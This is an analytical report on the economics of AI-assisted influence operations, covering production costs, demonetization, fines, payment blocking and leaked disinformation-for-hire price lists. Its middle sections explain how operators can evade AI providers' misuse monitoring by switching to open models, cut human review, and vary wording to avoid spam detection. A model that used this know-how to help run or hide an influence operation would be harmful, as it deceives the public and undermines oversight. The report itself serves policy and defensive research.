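# Making AI-enabled influence operations unprofitable: the economics and the evidence on what works

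## Who pays for influence operations and what "unprofitable" means

An influence operation is a coordinated effort to shift opinion or behaviour that hides who is behind it or how much real support it has. Governments, political parties, public relations firms and small businesses that only want advertising income all run such operations. The usual tools are fake social media accounts, websites that pose as local newspapers, influencers who do not disclose who pays them, and fake engagement (bought likes, comments or followers). AI models can now write the posts and make the pictures for very little money.

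Who counts as running an influence operation depends on the definition. Facebook's *Combating Influence Operations* (2021) defines these operations as "coordinated efforts to manipulate or corrupt public debate for a strategic goal". The company's rule against "coordinated inauthentic behavior" is narrower. Under Meta's *Inauthentic Behavior* policy, it covers only operations in which fake accounts are central. Facebook has said that many deceptive efforts do not meet that test, according to Columbia Journalism Review's *Facebook and the dilemma of coordinated inauthentic behavior*. Content mills are hard to classify. These businesses mass-produce political or sensational content to earn money from advertising or from platform payouts, which social media companies pay account holders according to views or engagement. A mill's owner may have no strategic goal, but a mill that poses as an American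 newsroom still hides who is behind it, and its readers see much the same posts that a hired propagandist would write.

### Three sources of money

The money for an influence operation comes from a client, an audience or a state. In *Commercial Disinformation*, Thomas and Reyes (2023) liken the client-funded business to a marketing firm and the audience-funded one to a merchandise retailer.

Disinformation-for-hire is the sale of influence operations by private firms to political, commercial or state clients. When a candidate hires such a firm, part of the money pays its writers, who may now use a language model. Another part buys accounts. An insider told the investigative journalism group Forbidden Stories that on arriving in a country the team first buys a hundred SIM cards, a hundred disposable phones and new computers, which it throws away at the end. The rest pays for distribution through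 those accounts, click farms (suppliers of fake engagement, using people, phones or software) and people with real followings. Cornelissen, Findlay and Scholtz (2026) describe coordinated networks of paid influencers in African elections, where economic need draws people into the work. A firm can also buy engagement, amplification and targeting separately on online marketplaces, according to *Disinformation-as-a-Service* (2026).

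A firm hired to run an influence operation keeps whatever part of its fee it doesn't spend, and the client pays for what the firm can show. The Citizen Lab's *BlackCore’s Influence Operations for Hire* (2026) examines BlackCore, an Israeli company that builds fake profiles, amplifies content and reports results to its clients. Thomas and Reyes point out that the agreed measure of success may be the number of posts, websites or followers, so a firm can fulfil its contract without changing anyone's mind. DiResta's *Production, Persuasion, and Power* (2026) treats the effect of AI-assisted foreign campaigns on public opinion as an open question, but the business can be lucrative whether or not the campaigns persuade people.

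The money earned from an audience usually comes from advertisers that have never heard of the site they are funding, because programmatic advertising uses automated auctions to place ads on sites the advertiser has usually not chosen individually. Center for the Study of Organized Hate's *Inside the Business of Monetizing American Hate From Cambodia* (2026) describes an example. Facebook pages that pose as small newsrooms in Seattle, New York and Washington post sensational or cut-off headlines, often about Muslims and immigrants. Readers who want the rest click through to a website that sells advertising space through Google AdSense. Operators supply the pages and the text, which is often plagiarised. Facebook's recommendation system does much of the distribution for free, as long as people keep clicking.

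Website advertising is only one source of revenue. 404 Media's *America's Polarization Has Become the World's Side Hustle* blames platform payouts for the many X accounts run by people in Nigeria, Bangladesh or Morocco posing as Americans. Thomas and Reyes also list merchandise, commissions on other people's products, and donations. *Generative Propaganda* (Daepp, Cuevas and colleagues, 2025), an interview study in Taiwan and India, describes content farms that build followings and can then sell these advertiser-financed audiences to other actors as distribution channels.

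A state that funds an influence operation doesn't need to earn its money back. In 2024 a US indictment alleged that the Russian broadcaster RT had sent $10 million through shell companies to Tenet Media, an American company, to make and distribute content with hidden Russian government messaging. *Counter-FIMI* (Colley, 2026), a report for NATO's strategic communications centre, summarises the case. Tenet supplied both the content and the YouTube channel, which had 316,000 subscribers. In the Doppelgänger campaign, Russian contractors cloned Western news sites under lookalike addresses, and some of the distribution was ordinary paid advertising. Meta earned $338,000 between August 2023 and November 2024 from at least 8,000 sponsored items linked to the campaign, according to investigations cited in *Defunding Deception* (Global Disinformation Index, 2026). Some of the money goes to individuals.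 Leaked documents about another Russian outfit, reported by Layan and Peruchon (2026), point to an alleged $3,000 a month for a South African political adviser.

The state needs no profit, but the people it hires generally do. Shekhovtsov (2025), in *The Kremlin's New Contractors*, describes a Russian "market for political warfare" in which initiatives from below work alongside state outlets such as RT. Steffen, Kroon and Wiewiorra (2025), in *The spread and impact of disinformation*, sort actors into state, economic and ideological groups, but acknowledge that these overlap, since states use commercial infrastructure and ideologues sell advertising. Someone who would post for free out of conviction may need the advertising income to do it full time.

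### The profit account

One line of arithmetic covers a firm and a content mill alike:

profit = income − content − accounts − distribution − replacement after removal − expected penalties

Income is the fee, or the sum of advertising, payouts, sales and donations. Content is the cost of writing posts and making images or video. Accounts covers phones, SIM cards, confirmed profiles and web domains, and distribution covers influencers, click farms and paid advertisements. Replacement is the cost of starting again after a platform removes an account or page, including the loss of its followers. An expected penalty is the penalty multiplied by the probability of having to pay it, so a one per cent chance of paying a $2,000 fine counts as $20.

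Invented figures for a small content mill show what cheap AI content does to this sum.

| Dollars per month | People write the content | A model writes it |
|---|---|---|
| Income | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Content | 400 | 20 |
| Accounts | 100 | 100 |
| Distribution | 150 | 150 |
| Replacement after removal | 50 | 50 |
| Expected penalties | 20 | 20 |
| Profit | 280 | 660 |

The mill with human writers stops making a profit once it loses 28 per cent of its income, while the mill with a model can lose up to 66 per cent and still break even. Cheap content therefore raises profit and also means that any measure aimed at income has to remove much more of it. Nearly all the remaining cost is for accounts, distribution and replacement, which still cost money even when text is free. Daepp and colleagues heard that Indian operators still paid people to post, because such labour was cheap there, and used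 AI to vary the wording so that the posts would look less like spam. If that works, it lowers replacement costs as well.

An influence operation can be unprofitable without losing money if the operator could earn more doing something else. According to Thomas and Reyes, operators who profit from engagement will post cute animals as readily as conspiracy theories, whichever draws more of it, so it may be enough to make political deception pay less than harmless content. But many operators are educated young people in poorer countries with few other jobs open to them, and an income that looks trivial in New York may be a good living there. Some firms that run influence operations also run normal marketing campaigns, so for them the comparison is with their legitimate work. A state has no profit to lose, so the nearest equivalent is what Colley calls deterrence, which means making the expected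 costs outweigh the expected gains in influence. Colley doubts that this could stop hostile states altogether and thinks it more realistic to hope that they pick other targets.

### Where the four interventions act

Demonetization cuts an account, page or site off from advertising income or platform payouts, whether or not its content stays up. It lowers the income of operations that make money from their audience, but has little effect on firms paid by a client.

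Payment blocking works through payment rails, the card networks, banks, payout services and cryptocurrency exchanges that move money to or from an operation. A bank that refuses a transfer may stop a client's fee or a mill's monthly payout. It may also stop the operator from buying accounts and hosting, so blocking can affect both the operation's revenue and its costs. Sanctions make blocking a legal requirement by forbidding companies to deal with a named person or firm.

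Fines raise the expected penalty. A court or regulator can base them on the operator's gain or on the harm done, but the chance of collecting matters as much as the amount. If an operator gains $100,000 and has a one in ten chance of paying, a fine equal to the gain has an expected cost of $10,000. The fine would have to be $1 million to cancel the gain.

Friction is anything that makes opening accounts, posting or spreading content take more money, time or effort. One example is SMS verification, where a platform texts a code to a phone number to confirm a new account. Friction also increases what an operator loses in a takedown. Removing a thousand accounts costs the operator $100 if a new account costs ten cents, but $10,000 if it costs ten dollars. The drawback is that honest users go through the same checks.

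### The case for acting on profit

The obvious alternative is to prohibit the operations and prosecute the people who run them, which works best when those people are within reach of the law. The Indian influencers and consultants whom Daepp and colleagues interviewed were very worried about arrest and lawsuits, and some turned down work because of it. A troll group or content farm abroad has no such worry if its host country has no extradition treaty and is unwilling to prosecute. But its income often passes through companies that a Western regulator can reach, as with the Cambodia-linked sites, which earn their money through Google.

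Much of the content is also lawful. The European Union's diplomatic service defines foreign information manipulation as "mostly non-illegal" behaviour, and Steffen and colleagues use the phrase "lawful but awful" for material that misleads even though it may be technically accurate. Laws that ban falsehood outright have a bad record. In *Market-Oriented Disinformation Research*, a 2025 book on the advertising trade, Diaz Ruiz describes how authoritarian governments have used "fake news" laws to jail journalists. Demonetization leaves the post up and withdraws a subsidy that nobody was obliged to provide. Somebody still has to decide which sites lose their income, and a company can decide badly or under political pressure, but the penalty for a publisher wrongly targeted is lost income rather than prison.

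Platforms have removed networks for years, and operators have rebuilt them. Colley describes the effect as "slowdowns rather than shutdowns". The Global Disinformation Index, which researches and promotes demonetization and so has a stake in the argument, says this happens because the funding arrangements stay in place when individual sites and pages disappear. If that is right, closing one advertising account could disrupt an operation more than closing fifty pages.

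### The case against

Colley argues that demonetization might deter some individuals and organisations but is unlikely to change the calculation of a well-funded hostile government, because states do not need the income. Governments do hire contractors, who have costs, but a government that wants the work done can cover those costs and pay extra for the risk. If state campaigns cause most of the harm, shutting down content mills will leave most of it in place, even though the mills are the most visible part of the problem.

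Wealthy clients can also pay more. Team Jorge, a group of Israeli contractors whom undercover reporters recorded, charges multimillion-dollar fees, according to OCCRP's *Hacks, Bots and Blackmail*. A hundred SIM cards and a hundred phones would be a very small share of such a fee, even at ten times the price. More expensive accounts might even help the highest-priced operators by driving out the cheap ones who serve local candidates and small businesses. How far buyers cut back when prices rise is a question for the economic models, and the answer could easily differ between a mayor and a ministry.

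The third objection is that the companies that would have to act have a financial reason not to. Platforms sell attention, and divisive content attracts it. Diaz Ruiz adds that an advertising platform that demonetizes a fake news site keeps the advertising money, which gives it a reason to act only on the most flagrant cases. The sums from any one campaign are too small to give a large platform a reason to protect it. Meta's $338,000 from Doppelgänger is about three millionths of its 2022 advertising revenue of $113.6 billion. The objection is stronger when applied to the whole system. Strict checks on who may earn money, and rankings that reward outrage less, would reduce engagement everywhere, including on honest pages. The Global Disinformation Index itself concludes that large-scale voluntary change is unlikely and that regulators will have to force it. Regulation would bring back some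 of the legal and political difficulty that acting on profit was supposed to avoid.

### Why the evidence is partial

Influence operators don't publish accounts, so each kind of evidence shows only part of their trade. Economic models show what would follow from assumed costs. Leaked documents and undercover recordings contain prices and promises, but Team Jorge made its claim of 33 presidential-level campaigns in a sales pitch, and Thomas and Reyes warn that nobody can independently verify it. Test purchases establish what a fake account costs, but not who else is buying. Auditors have to estimate a mill's earnings from outside because the platforms hold the payment records, and researchers who observe operations in the field see mainly the careless ones. Before-and-after studies can't easily separate the effects of a new policy from those of other changes in the same months. Legal records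 cover only the people prosecutors could reach, and trials of friction measure ordinary users more easily than operators in hiding. Deterrence is even harder to observe because, as Colley notes, an actor who decides against an operation rarely explains why. Even the research on fact-checking, the best-studied countermeasure, still has large gaps after hundreds of published studies, according to the Carnegie Endowment's *Countering Disinformation Effectively* (2024). Measures against profit have been studied far less.

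## Economic models of production costs and deterrence

AI most directly cuts the cost of producing content. *A Cost Analysis of Generative Language Models and Influence Operations* (Musser, 2023) gave the first formal account of how much a propagandist saves by using a language model instead of writers, and how much an AI company can reduce those savings by monitoring for misuse. Its equations cover writing short social media posts, but not the accounts that publish them or the effort of getting people to read them.

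### The cost of a post

If a writer earns w dollars an hour and writes L posts an hour, each post costs w/L dollars. Propaganda operations rarely publish either number, so Musser estimated ranges for both from press reports about Russian operations. Job advertisements from the Russian "troll factory" known as the Internet Research Agency and a reporter's job interview at a related outfit called Cyber Front Z suggest wages between $1.41 and $9.53 an hour. Output ranged from about 5 posts an hour for staff who managed Twitter accounts to 25 for staff who commented on other people's posts. A human-written post therefore costs between $0.06 and $1.91, and $0.44 on average.

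If a language model writes the posts and nobody checks them, the marginal cost (the cost of producing one more post) is just the cost of running the model. Musser calls this the inference cost (IC) and estimates it at $0.0006 to $0.024 for a post of about 40 tokens, the word fragments AI companies charge for. At these prices, full automation is always cheaper than paying writers. But Musser thought in 2023 that most operators would still want a person to check the output, except in campaigns that only try to distract people, where the quality of any one post hardly matters.

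A person who checks drafts brings in two more quantities. One is α, the number of times faster a person can prompt for and review a draft than write a post. The other is the usable rate p, the share of drafts that can go out after at most a light edit. Reviewing costs w/(αL) per draft and running the model adds IC. Since only a share p of the drafts is usable, the operator pays for 1/p drafts to get one post:

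cost per post = (w/(αL) + IC) / p

The language model saves money whenever this is less than w/L. IC is small compared with wages, and if we ignore it, w/L cancels, leaving the rule of thumb that α must be greater than 1/p. If one draft in four is usable, the reviewer has to work more than four times as fast as a writer. The rule does not depend on the wage, so it applies both in St Petersburg and in a country where labour is much cheaper, although the saving in dollars will be smaller there.

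Nobody has timed propagandists at this work, so Musser took α from studies of programmers using AI suggestions, which imply values from a little over 2 to about 10. He then drew 10,000 random combinations of values from the ranges for all his inputs. On average, the language model starts to save money at a usable rate of about 0.25 (95 per cent interval 0.12 to 0.51). At p = 0.75, a campaign of 10 million posts saves about $3 million (interval $430,000 to $9.4 million). These wide intervals reflect only Musser's uncertainty about his inputs and are not based on data from any observed campaign. He estimates from Twitter's own disclosures that networks tied to Serbia, Saudi Arabia and Turkey each exceeded 10 million posts between 2018 and 2021.

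At the midpoints of his ranges, w = $5.47, L = 15, α = 6, IC = $0.01 and p = 0.75. A post written by hand costs 5.47/15, or about $0.36. Reviewing a draft costs 5.47/(6 × 15), or $0.061. Adding a cent for the model and dividing by 0.75 gives about $0.09 per post. The operator saves roughly three quarters of the writing cost, and eight of the remaining nine cents are wages.

### Cheaper tokens and less review

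Musser's token prices date from June 2023. Zhang and Zhang (2025), in *The Economics of Information Pollution in the Age of AI*, cite unnamed industry reports that the price of access to generative AI fell by more than 90 per cent in two years. Cutting IC by 90 per cent, from $0.01 to $0.001, lowers the cost of a post only from 9.4 cents to 8.2, because the operator still has to pay the reviewer.

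Cutting most of the human review has a much larger effect on cost. If a second run of the model sorts the drafts, for another $0.001 per draft, and a person reviews only one draft in ten, the cost becomes (0.0061 + 0.002)/0.75, or about 1.1 cents.

| How the operator produces posts | Cost per post | Ten million posts |
|---|---|---|
| People write everything | $0.365 | $3.65 million |
| Model writes, a person reviews every draft, 2023 prices | $0.094 | $940,000 |
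| The same, with token prices 90 per cent lower | $0.082 | $820,000 |
| Lower prices, a person reviews one draft in ten | $0.011 | $108,000 |

Light review looks more realistic now than it did when Musser wrote. *AI Propaganda factories with language models* (2025) examined small models that an operator can run without a commercial provider, and concluded that fully automated production of influence content is already within reach. The usable rate still varies widely by language. According to *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026), which focuses on Africa, language models remain weak in many African languages, and the resulting factual and cultural mistakes can make fake personas easier to spot.

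The usable rate also depends on what a model will write. *InfoOps Bench* (2026) tested 17 models from 8 providers on content that would help spread particular claims on social media. Many of the safer models were safe because they avoided political content altogether. For a propagandist, such a model has a usable rate near zero, however well it writes. But operators can choose their model, so their costs depend on the usable rate of the best model that will do the job rather than the average across models.

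### What monitoring can add to the cost

A company that sells access to its model over the internet can look for propagandists among its customers and close their accounts. Let λ be the chance of detection for each draft and P the cost to the operator of getting caught. Monitoring then adds Pλ to every draft:

cost per post = (w/(αL) + IC + Pλ) / p

Musser assumes that an operator who loses an account opens another, which takes a worker between half an hour and two hours, so P, the cost of replacing the account, averages only $6.84. If the only alternative is going back to human writers, the company has to detect about 4 per cent of drafts (interval 0.9 to 12 per cent) before an operator with a usable rate of 0.75 gives up on the model, which means closing an account about every 25 drafts. Monitoring barely changes the operator's costs if the detection rate is below 0.1 per cent.

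Besides using human writers, an operator can download an open model and run it on hardware that no AI company watches. Monitoring then can't cost the operator more than switching would. Suppose that 75% of the monitored model's drafts are usable, compared with 70% of the open model's. After switching, the operator would need an average of 1.43 drafts per post instead of 1.33, so monitoring can add at most the cost of those extra drafts.

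Musser puts this cap at $740,000 over 10 million posts, with an interval from $44,000 to $3.0 million. But under his own equations, the extra drafts cost about $67,000 at the midpoints of his ranges. The most expensive combination of values in those ranges gives $930,000, less than a third of the top of his interval. Elsewhere in the paper he puts the cap below $250,000 for an open model that performs 90 per cent as well as the monitored one, and that figure does fit the equations. If the $740,000 estimate is an error, correcting it strengthens his conclusion that monitoring has little effect once a decent open model exists.

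Light review lowers the cap further. When a person checks only one draft in ten, the extra drafts cost less than $8,000 over the whole campaign, because bad drafts waste little staff time. If the sorting is poor, a worse model will also hurt the operator, because more embarrassing posts will get through and expose accounts.

Running an open model has set-up costs, which may keep the smallest operators on commercial services. In one of Musser's scenarios, an operator spends $600 to adapt an open model until it performs as well as a commercial one with a 0.1 per cent detection rate. The operator recovers this cost after about 130,000 posts (interval 38,000 to 420,000). Training a large model from scratch for $4.6 million saves money only beyond roughly 410 million posts, so he doubts that even governments have a financial reason to do it. He also doubts that propagandists look for the cheapest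 method. Some will settle for whatever is easy, and a refusal or a closed account may deter them. If so, monitoring works better against casual propagandists than the equations imply.

### Accounts and distribution limit the saving

Musser notes that maintaining many fake accounts often costs more than writing the posts. His equations can account for this with two added terms. If an account costs A dollars and survives for m posts before a platform removes it, accounts add A/m to the cost of each post, and distribution adds a further d.

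The next table uses invented values of $2 per account, 20 posts per account and $0.30 to distribute each post. Test purchases give a better estimate of what accounts cost.

| Dollars per post | People write | Model writes, full review | Model writes, light review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content | 0.365 | 0.094 | 0.011 |
| Accounts | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| Distribution | 0.300 | 0.300 | 0.300 |
| Total | 0.765 | 0.494 | 0.411 |
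| Saving on the total | none | 35% | 46% |

Writing made up 48 per cent of the original total cost, so the operation could save at most 48 per cent even if AI produced the text for free. The saving on a whole operation equals writing's share of total cost multiplied by the fraction of the writing cost that AI removes. For a firm that spends a tenth of its budget on writing, a 74 per cent saving on text comes to about 7 per cent of the budget. AI therefore cuts total costs most for operations that already spent most of their budget on writing, such as comment factories and content mills that get free distribution from a platform's recommendation system.

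Raising the price of accounts also increases an operator's costs by a larger proportion when text costs almost nothing to write. Doubling the price of an account adds ten cents to the cost of every post in the table, which raises the total by 13 per cent for the operator with human writers and by 24 per cent for the operator with a lightly reviewed model.

This holds only if accounts last as long as before. An operator who uses AI to vary the wording of posts may get 40 posts out of an account instead of 20, which would cancel the doubled price. But AI could also shorten an account's life. The personas in *AI Propaganda factories with language models* kept a remarkably steady style, which helps an operator sustain a character over months but may also give a platform a pattern to search for. Only observing real campaigns can show which effect is larger.

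### When a penalty deters

Monitoring imposes an expected penalty, Pλ, and economists have analysed penalties in this way since the 1960s. *Crime and Punishment* (Becker, 1974), first published in 1968, treats the offender as someone choosing between occupations. A person breaks the law if they expect to gain more from it than from using the same time and money elsewhere.

Write g for the gain from an operation, F for the fine and q for the probability of paying it. (The legal literature calls this probability p, a letter that here stands for the usable rate.) An operator who cares only about the average result goes ahead when g is greater than qF. The fine deters when

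q × F > g

The small content mill that uses a model makes a profit of $660 a month, or $7,920 a year. If its owner has a 2 per cent chance of paying a fine in any year, the fine has to exceed $396,000 for the expected fine to be larger than the profit.

In theory, an authority can raise either q or F. Polinsky and Shavell (2005), in *The Theory of Public Enforcement of Law*, show that the theory favours large fines and rare enforcement because catching people costs money, while raising a fine costs almost nothing. Several things undermine this result. Becker shows that people who enjoy risk respond more to a change in the probability than to an equal percentage change in the fine, while risk-averse people respond more to the fine, and nobody has established whether the people who run content mills enjoy risk or avoid it. Operators also act on what they believe the probability to be. A record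 fine in Brussels may change nothing for a page owner in Dhaka who never hears of it, and Polinsky and Shavell point out that people can take a long time to learn that enforcement has become tougher.

Mistakes by an authority weaken deterrence, because clearing guilty operators lowers the fine they expect and punishing innocent ones reduces the reward for staying honest. Suppose that an authority investigates one publisher in five and fines offenders $10,000, but clears 20 per cent of the guilty publishers it investigates and fines 10 per cent of the innocent ones. A guilty publisher expects to pay $1,600 and an innocent one $200. The deterrent is the difference of $1,400, compared with $2,000 if the authority made no errors. The same applies to demonetization, since a small news site that expects to be demonetized by mistake has less to lose by cheating.

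### Fines based on harm or on gain

The authority also has to decide whether the fine should reflect the harm done or take away the offender's gain. For a fine based on harm, the standard answer in Polinsky and Shavell is the harm divided by the probability of paying. An offender who causes $10,000 of harm and has a one in four chance of paying should face a fine of $40,000, so that the average payment equals the harm.

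Gain-based and harm-based fines both work if the authority measures everything correctly and catches everyone. Harm-based fines leave far more room for error, as Polinsky and Shavell (1993) show in *Should Liability Be Based on the Harm to the Victim*. Suppose a person gains $1,000 from a harmful act and a court estimates the gain at $950. A fine of $950 leaves a profit of $50, so the act is worth doing whether it causes $2,000 of harm or $200,000. If the fine is based on harm instead, the court can undervalue a $20,000 harm by half and still fine the person ten times the gain.

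They also calculated the effect in a hypothetical population of a million people whose possible gains and harms range from $1 to $100. When the authority misjudges gains and harms by at most $1, gain-based fines leave social welfare 32 per cent below its best level, and harm-based fines leave it less than 1 per cent below. Even when errors about harm reach $25, harm-based fines reduce welfare by only 4 per cent, compared with 35 per cent for gain-based fines.

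This argument applies poorly to influence operations because the advantage of harm-based fines depends on roughly accurate estimates of harm. A court estimating the harm from 500 fake accounts in an election could be wrong by a factor of a hundred, or could find no provable harm because no witness can say that the accounts changed their vote. The gain, by contrast, often appears in an invoice or in an advertising network's payment records.

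A compromise in the 1993 paper suits this situation better. The authority charges the estimated gain plus a margin large enough to cover likely underestimates. Because many operators escape, it should divide that sum by the probability that an operator pays. With an estimated gain of $950, a margin of $200 and an even chance of paying, the fine is $2,300. The expected penalty is then $1,150, which is enough to deter someone whose true gain is $1,000. Taking back only the gain from the half of offenders who get caught would leave the trade profitable.

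Another option is to penalise a dangerous act without waiting for harm. In their 2005 survey, Polinsky and Shavell use the example of a chemical tank with a 10 per cent chance of causing a $10 million spill. A $1 million fine for using the tank deters owners as much as a $10 million fine after a spill, and more owners can afford to pay it. A fixed penalty for each fake account sold would work in the same way, and courts would not have to guess what the buyers did with the accounts. A legislature or regulator would still have to choose the amount, but could do so once, when no election result was at stake.

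### Operators beyond the reach of a fine

A fine can't take more than the offender has. If the mill owner with a yearly gain of $7,920 has $10,000, the largest expected penalty at a 2 per cent chance of paying is $200. That chance would have to exceed 79 per cent for any fine to deter the owner. Many owners also live where the authority has no power to collect, so q, the chance of paying, is close to zero, and so is the expected penalty, whatever the size of the fine.

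Prison, the textbook remedy for offenders without money once fines have reached their limit, does little about an owner in a country that won't prosecute or extradite. Polinsky and Shavell's analysis of principals (people who commission work) and agents (people who carry it out) is more useful. If both can pay, it hardly matters which of them the court fines, because they can shift the cost between them by contract. But if the agent is poor, part of a fine on the agent goes unpaid, and the pair share the benefit. The fine should then fall on the principal, who will supervise the agent more closely.

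In disinformation-for-hire, the principal is the client or the firm, and the agents are freelancers with phones. A content mill has no client, so the nearest equivalent is the company that pays it, usually an advertising network or a platform. That company has money and an address, and it can see the mill's account. Holding it responsible would give it a reason to stop paying such mills, though whether the law should do so is a separate question.

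If a regulator fines the payer only for failing to carry out prescribed checks, a company that does the checks has no reason to look harder for the mills they miss. Fining it for every mill it pays, regardless of its efforts, gives it reason to look much harder, but also to drop any small publisher that seems risky. Because mistakes weaken deterrence, the risk of dropping legitimate publishers deserves as much attention as the risk of missing mills.

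Operators with money can hide it. Polinsky and Shavell mention cash, relatives, related companies and offshore accounts, and they recommend a separate and larger fine for concealing assets. Such a fine only works on operators the authority can audit, so it might deter a consultancy in London but is unlikely to deter a shell company that exists for a single campaign.

### Substitution and free entry

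The cap on monitoring costs follows from a general rule that a measure can't cost an operator more than the difference between its current method and the next best one. Suppose a mill earns $1,000 a month through one advertising network. A rival network would pay it $850, and selling merchandise to the same audience would bring in $500. If the first network bans the mill, it loses $150 a month. If only the rival bans it, it loses nothing. If both ban it, it loses $500. Two measures that have little effect when tested one at a time can therefore have a large effect together, and a study of a single company's ban will tend to underestimate the effect of a joint ban.

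Operators can also substitute one offence for another. According to Becker, how often a person commits an offence depends partly on the penalties for competing offences. Polinsky and Shavell argue that penalties should rise with harm, so that people who will offend anyway have a reason to choose the milder offence, an effect they call marginal deterrence. If a platform cuts off celebrity clickbait as firmly as fake local newsrooms, its penalties give operators no reason to choose the clickbait.

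In *Crime, Punishment, and the Market for Offenses*, Ehrlich (1996) defines the net return to an offence as the payoff minus direct costs, the wage the offender gives up, and the expected penalty. People differ in the minimum return they require to offend, so a rise in the return draws in people who had not offended before, and a fall drives out those who were closest to leaving.

By the same reasoning, cheaper text can increase the number of content mills. The small mill described earlier costs $720 a month to run with human writers and $340 with a model. If the owner could earn $200 a month in another job, the mill is worth running at any monthly income above $920 with writers or $540 with a model. A fixed pool of $9,200 a month for all such mills would therefore support ten mills with writers or seventeen with models.

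Removing five of the seventeen mills leaves twelve earning about $767 each, well above $540, so newcomers arrive until there are seventeen again. Criminologists call the removal of individual offenders incapacitation, and Ehrlich reports serious limitations to its effectiveness. Reducing the pool, by contrast, also affects newcomers. If advertisers and platforms withdraw 30 per cent of the money, the remaining $6,440 supports eleven mills. That is six fewer than before, but still one more than the full pool supported when people did the writing.

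Free entry does help demonetization in one way. As competitors arrive, income per mill falls from $1,000 towards $540, and the wide margin that an early adopter of AI enjoyed disappears. A moderate cut in payouts will then push some owners into other work straight away, starting with those who have the best alternatives. How closely the real market resembles this model depends on how many mills compete for the same readers, which nobody outside the platforms can easily count.

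The same reasoning applies to single posts. A post that earns two cents loses money if it costs 36 or even 9 cents to write, but makes money if it costs 1.1 cents. At that cost, a very large number of posts that were not worth writing become profitable, and only a severe cut in advertising rates would make them unprofitable again.

### Newer models, and what they leave out

Zhang and Zhang reach a similar result for a whole market. In their model, producers receive a share of advertising revenue, which depends on how prominently the platform shows their content, and pay for AI and skilled labour. The main assumption is that AI can replace people in making low-quality content but can only assist them in making high-quality content. When AI gets cheaper, the cost of low-quality content therefore falls faster, its supply rises and social welfare declines. Zhang and Zhang recommend combining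 taxes on polluting content, standards for showing where content came from, and legal duties for platforms.

Zhang and Zhang prove the result from their assumption but don't test it on data. Removing content lowers the platform's revenue in their equations, but the producer's profit has no term for removal. So the model can't directly show how takedowns affect a mill's decision to keep operating, though it can show what happens when a platform stops promoting poor content or pays less for it.

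*When Is Self-Disclosure Optimal?* (2026) models creators who choose whether to admit that they used AI. Viewers trust labelled content less, but the platform can penalise creators who hide their use of AI, so whether they disclose it depends on how the penalty compares with the lost trust. Unlike Musser's model, this one has earnings rise with quality. However, each creator publishes only one item, so the model doesn't cover operators who rely entirely on volume.

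*AI-Enabled Rent-Seeking* (2025) simulates 50 to 100 agents who can produce fake content while a regulator taxes, detects and discloses. Detection damages an agent's reputation, which lowers later earnings and makes further detection more likely. On social media, an operator can shed a bad reputation by buying a new account, so the price of accounts limits how strong this penalty can be.

*Coordinated incentives in AI-generated misinformation governance* (2026) criticises earlier work for idealising rewards and punishments. It analyses how regulators, AI companies and users adapt to one another over time, but does not include firms that sell influence operations. *Small models, big threats* (2026) measures computing power instead of dollars. It breaks past campaigns into series of posts and estimates how much computation an AI model would need to reproduce them, at scales such as 1,000 or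 1,000,000 tweets. That is a good way to find out whether hardware is an obstacle, but it doesn't measure a campaign's reach, since tweets take the same computation to generate whether or not anyone reads them.

These models also leave out the clients who buy campaigns. Musser fixes the number of posts in advance, and Zhang and Zhang's producers earn their money from advertising, so neither model can show how much buyers cut back when campaigns become more expensive, which economists call the price elasticity of demand. If, hypothetically, a 10 per cent price rise made mayors buy 10 per cent less and ministries 1 per cent less, friction would reduce local campaigns but barely affect national ones. None of these models provides real figures.

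The largest omission is the quality and persuasiveness of the content. Musser left these out deliberately and thought that his figures therefore understated the appeal of AI, since language models avoid the copied phrases and clumsy translations that have exposed many campaigns. *InfoOps Bench* cites experimental evidence that AI-written content can shift people's attitudes. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* warns that grammatically plausible text may still fail to persuade in a particular political and cultural setting. These findings can both be true, because participants in experiments are paid to read the message, while people running fake accounts have to attract readers.

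As a rough illustration, suppose that a post costs $0.765, reaches 100 people and changes the mind of one reader in 10,000. Changing one mind then costs $76.50. Making the text free would lower that to $40, while doubling the persuasive effect instead would lower it to $38.25. For a propagandist who wants to change minds, a better message could therefore be worth as much as free text. A hired firm paid for posts and followers would benefit only from the saving on text.

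## Leaked price lists, contracts and investigations of firms that sell disinformation

Economic models of influence operations mostly leave out the client, even though clients provide all of a hired firm's income. Brochures, undercover recordings and leaked accounts provide some of the missing information. The most detailed come from contractors and networks that work for the Russian state, so outsiders know far more about this one very large customer than about the mayors and businesses that also buy these services.

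### How big the trade is

The usual figures come from the University of Oxford's *Industrialized Disinformation* (Bradshaw, Bailey and Howard, 2021). It found private firms running manipulation campaigns for governments or political parties in 48 countries in 2020, up from 25 in 2019 and 9 in 2017. It also counted more than 65 such firms since 2018 and about $60 million in contracts since 2009.

The spending that Bradshaw and colleagues at Oxford documented over twelve years averages only $5 million a year worldwide. They counted only confirmed reports and suspect that the true amount is much higher. A single Russian network had a budget of about $7.3 million for ten months of 2024, roughly an eighth of the documented twelve-year total.

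The team searched news coverage, reviewed other research, wrote country studies and asked experts to check them. The count therefore includes only firms that somebody has exposed, and some of the growth since 2017 may reflect more reporters looking for them. The researchers relied on English-language reporting for some countries, including India, Indonesia and the Philippines, and probably missed small local firms there. They also left out firms that work only for businesses. But their definition of manipulation includes misleading advertisements that a party runs under its own name, which this report does not count as influence operations.

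Later overviews have not replaced these numbers, so the best-known count predates cheap language models. Thomas and Reyes still cited the 48 countries in 2023, and EUvsDisinfo, a European Union project that tracks disinformation, describes a global industry without counting its firms.

### Two sales pitches

A brochure from Aglaya, a company that sold internet attack services, leaked in 2016. The security writer Bruce Schneier quoted its terms from the news site Motherboard in *Internet Disinformation Service for Hire* (2016). Aglaya offered to discredit a person or company by flooding search results and social networks, in campaigns of eight to twelve weeks. It charged €2,500 a day, or €140,000 to €210,000 per campaign if it billed for every day of the week. For another €1 million, it offered to create false criminal charges against the target.

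A price list shows what a firm asked for, but not that anyone paid it. Experts who read Aglaya's brochure for Motherboard thought some of the services were probably exaggerated or invented. The pricing is also odd. Aglaya promised to keep going until the material caught on, but it quoted a daily rate, so a slow campaign would earn it more than a quick one.

Team Jorge, a group of Israeli contractors with multimillion-dollar fees, pitched its services to undercover reporters, who published the story in February 2023. The group offered hacking and blackmail as well as disinformation. Its alleged leader claimed to have software that controlled more than 30,000 fake personas, each with accounts on several services, sometimes including shopping sites. The reporters recorded demonstrations of hacking and of planting false stories, so the group evidently had some real capabilities.

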